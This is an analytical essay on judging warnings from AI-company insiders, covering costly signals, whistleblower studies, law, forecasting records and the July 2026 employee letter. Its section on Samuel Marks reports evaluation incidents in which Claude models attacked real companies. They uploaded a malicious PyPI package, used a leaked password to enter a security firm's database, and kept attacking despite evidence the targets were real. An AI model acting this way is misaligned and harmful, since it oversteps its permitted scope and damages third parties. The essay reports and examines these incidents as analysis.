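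Some people keep shares because they can't get rid of them. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months believing that the leading AI companies were enormously overvalued. He still had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, but it would be a mistake to read that as confidence in the company.

Staying in the job is more of a choice, and people can have sincere reasons for it. A researcher who works on controlling AI may think that the company will go ahead with or without her, and that her replacement would be worse. That reasoning is also convenient for someone with valuable shares still to vest, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it is rationalisation. An employee could answer the suspicion by keeping the job but giving away the shares, which would remove most of the financial motive.

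Employees who warn publicly without resigning also take a risk, as Evan Hubinger did when he posted that he agreed with Coxon. The size of the risk depends on the employer. Hubinger probably didn't expect to be fired, since Dario Amodei said a few days later that he mostly agreed with Coxon too, and a senior researcher presumably had some idea of his chief executive's views. The same post would be a stronger signal of sincerity from someone at a company that punished dissent.

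Several OpenAI employees endorsed *A Right to Warn* anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to the NZ Herald. Because these employees are unnamed, readers can't cite a personal sacrifice as evidence of their sincerity, but also can't sensibly accuse them of seeking fame.

### Costly signals from companies

Companies can send costly signals too. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adapts ideas from the study of international relations to AI and distinguishes four kinds. A company can tie its hands by making a public promise that it would suffer for breaking. It can sink costs by spending money upfront that it can't recover. It can commit to instalment costs, which it pays over time, for example by submitting to continuing inspection. Or it can accept reducible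 costs, which it pays early but may earn back through its later conduct, for example by investing in models that are easier to understand.

Anthropic tried to bind itself by committing to pause training, but the commitments were only as strong as the penalty for abandoning them. The company still completed a record share sale after dropping them, so the penalty can't have been very heavy. A contract requiring it to pay customers or a charity if it resumed training too early would have been more convincing.

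In the report's best-known example, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something of similar ability. The CSET researchers interpreted this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid hastening a race, and contrasted it with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which apparently encouraged competitors to cut corners. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a valuable chance to be first, which no later success could restore. But a delay is informative only if the company could have gained by launching, and a company short of computing power or unsure of its product might have waited anyway.

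Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to her about the passage shortly before the board removed him. One could say that she was praising a competitor her friends admired, or that she showed some independence by criticising a company she helped to govern. Neither account of her motives changes when the companies released their products.

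Signals from companies are hard to compare with those from employees because the people who make a corporate decision rarely bear most of its cost. When a company delays a product, the loss falls on thousands of shareholders, whereas Kokotajlo and his wife would have borne the loss of his equity alone.

### Zealots make sacrifices too

In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected the world to end that October. They were clearly sincere, but they were wrong. A sacrifice shows how strongly people hold a belief, but they can hold it strongly without good evidence.

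A sacrifice may even make a warning less convincing to listeners who suspect ideology. Suppose a listener is certain that an insider is sincere, but thinks she is equally likely to be an ordinary insider or a zealot, as in the earlier examples, where the zealot warns almost as often when there is no danger as when there is. Her warning raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 percent to 14.5 percent. If 10 percent of ordinary insiders and 30 percent of zealots would give up a fortune to speak, then her giving one up should make the listener think she is more likely to be a zealot, and the estimate falls to 12.5 percent. If zealots were no more willing than ordinary insiders to give up a fortune, the estimate would stay at 14.5 percent.

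Listeners who suspect ideology would learn more from admissions that weaken a speaker's case than from financial sacrifices. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. The admission cost him no money, but a zealot would have been less likely to weaken his own story while millions of people were listening.

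## Whether sincere insiders are more often right

William Miller's followers sincerely believed a prophecy that failed. Individual cases can show that sincere people and people with something to gain are each sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but not which group is wrong more often. To learn that, a researcher would need to compare the share of true claims in each group.

| | The claim was right | The claim was wrong |
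|---|---|---|
| Sincere, with little to gain | Roger Boisjoly on the space shuttle's seals | Blake Lemoine on a sentient chatbot (probably) |
| With a strong interest | Bradley Birkenfeld on hidden Swiss accounts | Curveball on Iraqi germ trucks |

Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned in a memo that the rubber seals between the rockets' sections could fail and kill a crew. On 27 January 1986 he and his colleagues argued against launching *Challenger* in freezing weather, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board, and a presidential commission traced the accident to a failed seal.

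Birkenfeld, an American banker at UBS in Geneva, told the US authorities in 2007 how the bank helped rich Americans hide money from the IRS. He had taken part and went to prison for it, and in 2012 he collected a $104 million reward. By then UBS had admitted the scheme and paid $780 million. Birkenfeld had a strong interest in being believed and was telling the truth about the bank, so such an interest doesn't make a speaker insincere.

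### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine is harder to place in the table. He was a software engineer at Google who began testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for prejudiced language in 2021 and became convinced that it was sentient, or able to feel. He shared his evidence outside the company and published his conversations with the chatbot. Google put him on leave in June 2022 and fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. He had little to gain that was worth losing his job, and few people doubted his sincerity.

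Google disputed what the conversations meant but not that they had taken place, so Lemoine was a good enough witness to what LaMDA wrote. But LaMDA's statements about itself were not reliable. When asked what made it happy, it mentioned spending time with friends and family, but it had neither. A program trained on vast amounts of human writing would produce sentences about joy and loneliness whether or not it felt anything, so those sentences are almost no evidence either way. Lemoine had also asked leading questions, telling the chatbot he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient.

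Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness and no accepted test for it, so nobody has settled whether a system of this kind could be sentient. The philosopher David Chalmers, who took the possibility more seriously than most, put the chance that the language models of that time were conscious at under 10 percent. Lemoine's claim was therefore probably false, and his evidence did not support his confidence in it. He told the Washington Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not a scientist. His job gave him access to the chatbot, but neither that access nor losing the job made him better able to judge whether it had feelings.

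### What studies of whistleblowers measure

Economists and doctors have studied whistleblowers in larger numbers, though mostly to answer other questions.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 percent). To exclude baseless accusations, they dropped lawsuits that a court had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. The filter is sensible but imperfect, since an innocent company may pay $3 million to end a lawsuit, and a guilty one may have its case dismissed or settle for less.

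The 17 percent is the share of frauds that employees exposed, not the share of employees' accusations that were true. If employees exposed 17 frauds out of 100, they might have made 20 accusations and been right 85 percent of the time, or made 170 and been right 10 percent of the time. The figure would be 17 percent either way.

Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where informants can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Rewards seem to have prompted many accusations solid enough to pass the study's filter. They may also have prompted false ones, which the filter would have removed from the sample.

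For a 2010 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies under the same reward law. All 26 said the money had not motivated them, and only six had set out to use the law. Of the 22 who worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to get the problem fixed internally. Their rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of about $3 million, and people who have received that much may prefer to remember acting on principle. More importantly, every case in the sample had ended in a settlement. Without failed accusations for comparison, the interviews can't show whether informants who acted on principle were right more often than those who wanted the money.

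British financial regulators argued in 2014 that rewarding whistleblowers would encourage malicious reports. In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo reviewed the research on this and other objections and found no good evidence that American reward programmes had produced a flood of false claims. However, the data they reviewed seldom record whether a claim was false. The US Justice Department joins fewer than a quarter of the lawsuits that informants file under the False Claims Act, but it may decline a case because the evidence is thin, the sum is small or its lawyers are busy.

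Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports that employees had made through internal hotlines at about a thousand American public companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 percent less in settlements over three years. This would be hard to explain if most of the reports had been malicious or mistaken. But well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits, and lawsuits are a better measure of how much trouble a company is in than of whether its employees' reports were true.

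The closest thing to an accuracy rate comes from NAVEX, which runs many of these hotlines. Its annual figures typically show that employers find support for a little over two in five of the reports they investigate. The employer decides what counts as support, and most reports concern matters such as harassment or expenses, so the rate can't simply be applied to warnings about AI. It does suggest that an ordinary employee complaint is neither almost certainly true nor almost certainly false.

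None of these researchers compared the accuracy of sincere and self-interested informants. But their results count against the assumption, often used to discount warnings, that people who stand to gain from an accusation are usually wrong.

### Jan Leike on computing power

AI insiders have made too few checkable claims for anyone to calculate how often they are right, but some of the claims can be checked individually. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he made a judgement about "shiny products" and also a factual claim that his team had been "struggling for compute", meaning the processors needed to run its experiments.

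In July 2023, OpenAI had promised to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to the problem Leike's team was working on. A few days after he resigned, *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the company had never come close to providing that share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI still had three years to deliver, but it had just disbanded the team, ten months after making the promise.

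The claim about computing power is probably true. OpenAI did not produce figures to contradict the six people who spoke to *Fortune*, and Altman answered Leike by saying "he's right we have a lot more to do". But the six were anonymous, and some may have been Leike's colleagues with the same complaint, so they cannot be counted as six independent witnesses. OpenAI has not published the allocation records that would settle the matter.

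The judgement that safety had taken a back seat gained some support in July 2024, when the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. A company spokeswoman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that OpenAI had cut corners. People can still disagree about whether a week was enough.

### Samuel Marks on the break-ins

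In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its models. Readers can use it to check each part of Marks's statement that models had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked.

The models did break into real companies' systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

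In these four incidents, the company that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out of anything and "hacked their way out" is wrong. The phrase better fits OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

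Marks was right that nobody had asked the models to attack real companies, but in each test the model was asked to break into a fictional target. It was also told that it had no internet access, and none of the instructions listed which systems were off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company with the same name as the fictional target, but carried on because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

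The evidence shifted in Marks's favour on the most disputed question, whether the incidents were accidents or bad behaviour. In July Anthropic had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Like Lemoine with LaMDA, Anthropic had made overly strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote, and the company admitted this.

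The assessment also limits what anyone can infer from Marks's sentence. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did or had pursued any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also published much that embarrassed it and has given the non-profit METR wide access to investigate independently.

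The main point of Marks's statement was therefore true, and a reader who dismissed it because of his views on extinction would have missed that. Taken literally, though, the statement wrongly implied that Anthropic's models had escaped from a sealed environment.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts

Kokotajlo has the longest public record of any of these insiders. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined history of the next five years. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions about the years that had already passed.

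| Year described | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Kokotajlo's predictions were fully right 54 percent of the time, and the share fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. How impressive that is depends on how hard the predictions were, and few people in 2021 were describing chatbots that write notes to themselves and then turn into agents. One person graded the predictions and changed several scores after discussing them with Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

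Kokotajlo wrote the essay before he joined OpenAI, so his best-known success is evidence of his judgement about technology, not of the value of inside access. This counts against both critics who say his views came from the company's hype and admirers who trust him because he worked there.

Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), imagined AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group considered that the single most likely year, though its median forecasts were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared how fast each measure was moving with the scenario's prediction and concluded that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75 percent in July.

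Some of the misses were large. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The actual best score reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The graders were assessing their own predictions, but they did not choose the most flattering method. They rejected averaging over all the individual predictions, which would have given 75 percent in February, because too many of the predictions were about computing power.

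METR's measurements offer a check from outside the group. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The AI Futures Project had calculated that progress at the speed of *AI 2027* would bring a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching 120 hours from 27 takes slightly more than two doublings, so the public models were almost eight months behind. The true gap is probably wider, because the 120 hours are for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, a harder standard. However, companies have stronger models that they haven't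 released.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because the level that progress has reached is less well established than its speed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however it was calculated, but that errors in estimating how long people take could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

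By a different measure, reality is ahead of the scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led Kokotajlo's group to conclude that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had imagined. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. The group, often accused of exaggerating, had been too cautious here. But Anthropic had removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate that did most to change the group's mind.

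Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks these forecasts are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons he extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Real work is messier than a test with a clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar finding at METR, where researchers asked models to design new evaluations and staff judged none of the results useful.

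Kokotajlo's record is therefore good on the direction of progress and mixed on its speed, though the assessment depends on the measure used. He has also revised his forecasts in both directions. The group moved its dates later during 2025, but in April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

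Forecasters with less money at stake than the heads of AI companies did worse over the same period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world politics and no particular stake in AI, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it. The company heads, who stood to gain the most from optimism, were only slightly too optimistic. Ignoring them because they owned shares would have made a forecast worse.

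That result is limited because people who always predict fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast. Eighteen months of accurate forecasts during a boom don't show whether an executive understands the technology or would have made the same forecast in a slump.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

Nobody can yet score Evan Hubinger's forecast of a roughly 10 percent chance of extinction, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score it. A safe decade would barely count against the forecast, since it would favour an estimate of 1 percent over his by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90).

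A forecast of catastrophe has several steps, and an insider's record of predicting capabilities, such as having foreseen chatbots, supports only the first. In an invented example, an insider gives a 60 percent chance that AI will soon surpass all human experts, a 30 percent chance that such systems would pursue aims nobody intended, and a 20 percent chance that people would then fail to stop them. The product is 3.6 percent. An outstanding record on capabilities might persuade a listener to raise the first number to 90 percent, which brings the total to 5.4 percent. But if that listener also thinks the last number should be 2 percent instead of 20, the total is about half of one percent, and the insider's past success at predicting test scores doesn't help settle which of those two numbers is right.

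The steps also call for different methods. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), Cleo Nardo, who identifies as one of these forecasters, argues that they did well on capabilities largely by trusting that straight lines on graphs would continue. Nardo checks each claim in *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that the technical predictions held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Whether people could stop a dangerous system depends heavily on governments and companies, the area where the forecasters' record is weakest. There is also no trend in past AI catastrophes to extrapolate.

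People who agree about capabilities can still disagree about the danger. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with the researcher Ege Erdil, who doesn't expect full automation of work until around 2040. They disagreed about, among other things, how future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's systems are mostly pleasant. The incidents at Anthropic are relevant because they show models doing real harm in pursuit of a task. But they are weak evidence about what a system with its own goals would do, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had such goals.

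The two men also disagree about whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given the actual outcome at least 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given the actual outcome at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did. One such forecast wouldn't prove much, but a few dozen would.

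### Why famous cases mislead

A warning that people heed can look exactly like a false alarm. Boisjoly is famous because *Challenger* was destroyed. If his managers had postponed the launch until a warm day, the shuttle would probably have flown safely, and his colleagues might have remembered him as the engineer who delayed a mission for nothing.

Famous cases can make whistleblowers seem right more often than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that employees make 1,000 serious warnings, of which 300 are true. Reporters and historians remember 20 percent of the true ones, because an accident or a court case proved them right, and 1 percent of the false ones. The famous warnings would then include 60 true ones and 7 false ones. Judging from these, people would think whistleblowers are right about 90 percent of the time, when the real figure is 30 percent.

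Jacob Coxon's posts became famous within days, long before anyone could know whether his forecast was right. The public has therefore not been selecting AI insiders' warnings for accuracy, and has probably been selecting them for how alarming they are. A researcher who tests a model and finds nothing worrying has no reason to write a thread about it, and few people would share it if she did. To learn how often insiders are right, someone would have to collect their assessments before the outcomes were known, including the dull ones.

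## How to weigh a warning when the motive is unknown

Nobody has collected those assessments, so someone who hears a new warning seldom knows how often people like the speaker are right, or what this speaker wants. Employment tribunals have the same difficulty when a company dismisses an employee who reported it. They must decide whether to protect her, and the company may well argue that she acted out of spite.

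### What the law does with motive

That argument doesn't work under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers. Employees need reasonable grounds, based on what they knew at the time, to believe that their report is true. They lose protection if they deliberately lie, but not if they make an honest mistake. According to the preamble, their motives "should be irrelevant in deciding whether they should receive protection". They can report a reasonable suspicion without proof, even about a breach that hasn't happened yet but very likely will. The rules don't cover unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay, so they might not have covered Daniel Kokotajlo's remark about what "some employees believed".

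British law used to protect whistleblowers only if they acted in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal decided that an employee who believed her allegations could still fail this test if she made them mainly out of personal hostility. Later that year Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into the murders by the doctor Harold Shipman, recommended dropping the requirement. Parliament did so in the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013. A worker must now reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest, but she can still be protected if she resents her manager. If the tribunal finds that she acted in bad faith, it may cut her compensation by up to 25 percent.

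There are good reasons to keep motive out of the main decision. A good-faith test encourages employers to investigate the employee instead of the complaint, as Brown & Williamson did with Jeffrey Wigand. It also discourages people with a grudge from reporting real dangers, and it lets an employer that mistreats a critic use her resentment against her.

A tribunal that protects an employee has decided only that the company shouldn't have punished her for making her claim, not that the claim is true. The public still has to decide whether to believe her. It helps to apply the tribunal's test, by considering what she knew and whether a sensible person would have drawn the same conclusion from it.

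AI employees in the United States have weaker protection. Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, would protect them when they disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, as federal law already protects government staff. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending them to contractors. According to Sayidali and colleagues, both proposals require only a reasonable belief and would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Neither proposal had become law as of August 2026.

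California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026, but only when they report a breach of the law itself or a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who trained models and announced his concerns on X, would probably have met neither requirement.

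### Learning from people with opposed interests

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, shows when a listener can learn the truth from people who are all pursuing their own interests. In their model, people may hide facts but cannot lie, because the listener can verify anything they disclose.

Suppose a company has run ten safety tests and wants to look safe. If it passed all ten, it will publish the results. A suspicious listener who sees no results will therefore assume at least one failure. That gives a company with one failure a reason to publish, since silence makes it look worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to a company with two failures, and so on, until only a company that failed every test has nothing to gain by publishing. The listener gets the truth because she knows what the company wants and which tests it ran.

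Someone judging a warning needs to know much less if she hears from two parties with opposed interests. If she is about to reach the wrong conclusion, at least one party would prefer the right conclusion and will produce the evidence for it. The company will show her the tests it passed, and its critic will show her the failures. This works even if the critic is bitter and the company is greedy.

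Several of these conditions don't hold for AI companies. A critic who knows about a failed test may be bound by a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders don't know which tests a company has run, so when it publishes no result, they can't tell whether the result was bad or there was no test. No document can verify a forecast of catastrophe. An executive and an alarmed employee may also both benefit if people think AI is extremely powerful, and then neither has much reason to publish evidence that it is weaker than it looks. That evidence has to come from others, such as the sceptic Ramez Naam.

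Requiring companies to list each safety test before running it would remove one of these obstacles, because a missing result would then be easy to notice.

### Why an honest employee may keep quiet

Even an honest person who is free to speak may withhold what she knows. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris imagines an unprejudiced adviser who has concluded that an affirmative action programme isn't working. If she says so, people may think she is racist and ignore her advice in future. She may therefore recommend the programme, even if she cares about her reputation only because she wants people to listen to her next time.

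An AI employee who fears being called a doomer is in a similar position. In a hypothetical case, a manager thinks that one new model in five is dangerous. He thinks his tester is 70 percent likely to be fair and 30 percent likely to be a doomer who calls every model dangerous. A fair tester always recognises a dangerous model and never raises a false alarm. The manager delays a launch if he puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 40 percent or more.

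If a fair tester reports a dangerous model this year, the manager puts the chance that it is dangerous at 45 percent and delays the launch. But the warning also lowers his confidence that she is fair from 70 percent to 32, because a doomer is five times as likely as a fair tester to give one. If she reports another dangerous model next year, he will put the chance at only 27 percent and go ahead with the launch. If she had kept quiet this year, he would have been certain that she was fair and would have believed next year's warning. She has a one in five chance of needing his trust next year, so keeping quiet now makes sense to her if next year's danger could do more than five times as much harm as this year's.

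If every fair tester reasons this way, only doomers give warnings, and the manager learns nothing about a model from either a warning or silence. The insult deprives him of this information even if he never insults a tester himself.

Checking the first warning would solve most of the problem. If the manager confirmed that the model was dangerous, he would know that either kind of tester would have reported it, so his confidence in this tester would stay at 70 percent. He would then act on her second warning too.

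At a company where most people are frightened of AI, a researcher may also keep reassuring results to herself so that colleagues don't think she is complacent. If Nathan Lambert is right about the atmosphere at Anthropic, outsiders should be as interested in what its calmer employees aren't saying as in the warnings from its alarmed employees.

### The July 2026 letter

It is harder to dismiss one employee as a doomer when many colleagues have signed the same statement. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to back international work on tools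 for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

On the first day, 1,134 AI insiders signed a request to Washington for a way to slow AI (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026), and Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was "striking" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

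Critics replied that China wouldn't wait, that the companies "could just stop", and that large developers were trying to keep out smaller ones. Robert O'Callahan, who signed, answered the last charge in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that every signatory he knew was sincere, and suspected that people who alleged hidden motives were partly afraid that the warning might be true. His testimony is some evidence of the sincerity of the signatories he knew, but his explanation of the critics also attributes a motive to them, and it doesn't answer their point about China.

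Others thought the letter too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger. The blogger thezvi, who reprinted Soares's commentary in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought that the word "stop" would have cost the letter many signatures. Some signatories were blunter in their own comments; OpenAI's Leo Gao, for example, wrote of a "deadly race". The fear that Morris describes may partly explain the mild wording, but any text that more than a thousand people have to agree on will probably be cautious.

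Signing was fairly safe at the two companies that supplied most of the names. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing there is therefore little evidence of courage, and the wording wasn't independent of the employers. Meta's employees may have risked more. On the day the letter appeared, their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

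In an early count reproduced by thezvi, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 10, 3 and 2 percent of each company's staff, based on rough totals from LinkedIn. The employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the letter. An anonymous survey of a random sample would be better evidence of what AI employees think than even a long list of supporters.

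More than 1,300 signatures are strong evidence that concern is widespread at these companies, but much weaker evidence that the concern is justified, because the signatories, like the colleagues who backed Coxon, share sources and employers. Statisticians have a formula for averaging estimates whose errors are related. If n people each give an estimate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the average is as precise as one from

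**n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]**

independent people. With 1,300 people and a correlation of only 0.05, the answer is about 20. Another 10,000 signatures would barely change it, because the number can never exceed 1 divided by r. The correlation among AI employees is unknown, and 0.05 is only an illustration. Still, staff at different companies have worked with different unreleased systems. If they separately published measurements of how much those systems speed up research, their agreement would count for much more than their signatures do.

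The companies' interests are more relevant to who should write the rules. In September, Amodei published his own plan for pacing AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to regulate. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump foolish for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both positions are consistent, because a government can believe a company's warning and still refuse to let the company draft the law.

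### A procedure for an invented warning

Suppose an engineer resigns from an AI company. Her manager denied her a promotion in the spring, and a charity that funds AI safety work once paid for her degree. She writes that the company launched its latest model before finishing a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. She adds that managers there don't take safety seriously, and that AI will probably kill millions of people within ten years.

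A listener should first separate the insider's report about the test from her judgement about the managers and her forecast. Her grievance may have influenced the judgement, and her background may have influenced the forecast, but neither is evidence of when the test finished.

The next step is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting her. The launch date is public. The test log would show whether the test was late, but the company won't release it. Its published safety report describes the test without giving a date, and the listener thinks this omission is twice as likely if the test was late as if it was on time. If the listener first gave her claim a 20 percent chance, the omission raises it to 33 percent.

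The listener should look for a witness who would prefer the claim to be false, such as the manager who approved the launch. Suppose the claim is that a test was late, and the manager would admit this 40 percent of the time if it were true and wrongly say it 2 percent of the time if it were false. An admission would multiply the odds that the test was late by 20. A denial would change the odds much less, multiplying them by about 0.6, because he would often deny a late test even if it happened.

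The listener needs to consider the engineer's motives only at this point. The table uses the earlier likelihood ratios for a warning from someone with even odds of being sincere (1.63) and from someone the listener trusts completely (2.67). It assumes that the manager isn't just repeating what the engineer said.

| Evidence besides her word | Probability without her word | If the listener half trusts her | If the listener fully trusts her |
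|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| The missing date and the manager's denial | 23% | 33% | 45% |
| The missing date and the manager's admission | 91% | 94% | 96% |

A long argument about her promotion could change the estimate by about two percentage points after an admission and by twelve after a denial, so her motives matter most when the other evidence is poor.

Her other claims are harder to check. Launch records could show how often managers overruled the safety team, and a former executive who still owns shares would be a useful witness. To assess the forecast, the listener can examine her argument, her record and what she believed before she joined. If these checks don't settle the question, the listener will have to give more weight to her motives and background, and should stay close to the original estimate.

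An urgent warning may leave no time for this kind of checking. If a model already on sale can help people make weapons, a month spent looking for witnesses could be disastrous.

People can take precautions before they decide whether to believe a warning. Suppose an engineer says her company skipped a test of its model, and a listener who ignored her completely would still put the chance of that at 20 percent. Suspending the model for a week while a regulator reads the test log would cost $20 million, and if the company did skip the test, the suspension would prevent an expected $500 million of harm. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if the chance of a skipped test is above 4 percent, so nobody needs to settle the engineer's motives first. The EU whistleblower directive treats urgency in a similar way. Employees normally have to report to their employer or the authorities before going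 public. They can go public at once if the danger is imminent, but they still need reasonable grounds for thinking it is.

Taking precautions whenever they are easy invites abuse, since anyone could delay a launch by alleging a large enough disaster. Limiting each suspension to the time needed to check the warning, and recording who raised false alarms, would reduce that risk.

The reply works less well for Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving AI. A ban would cost far more than a week's sales, and nobody can settle from a test log whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so governments would have to decide on incomplete evidence. They would also need a way to verify that every developer had stopped. The employees who signed the July letter wanted work on verification tools to begin before anyone needed them.
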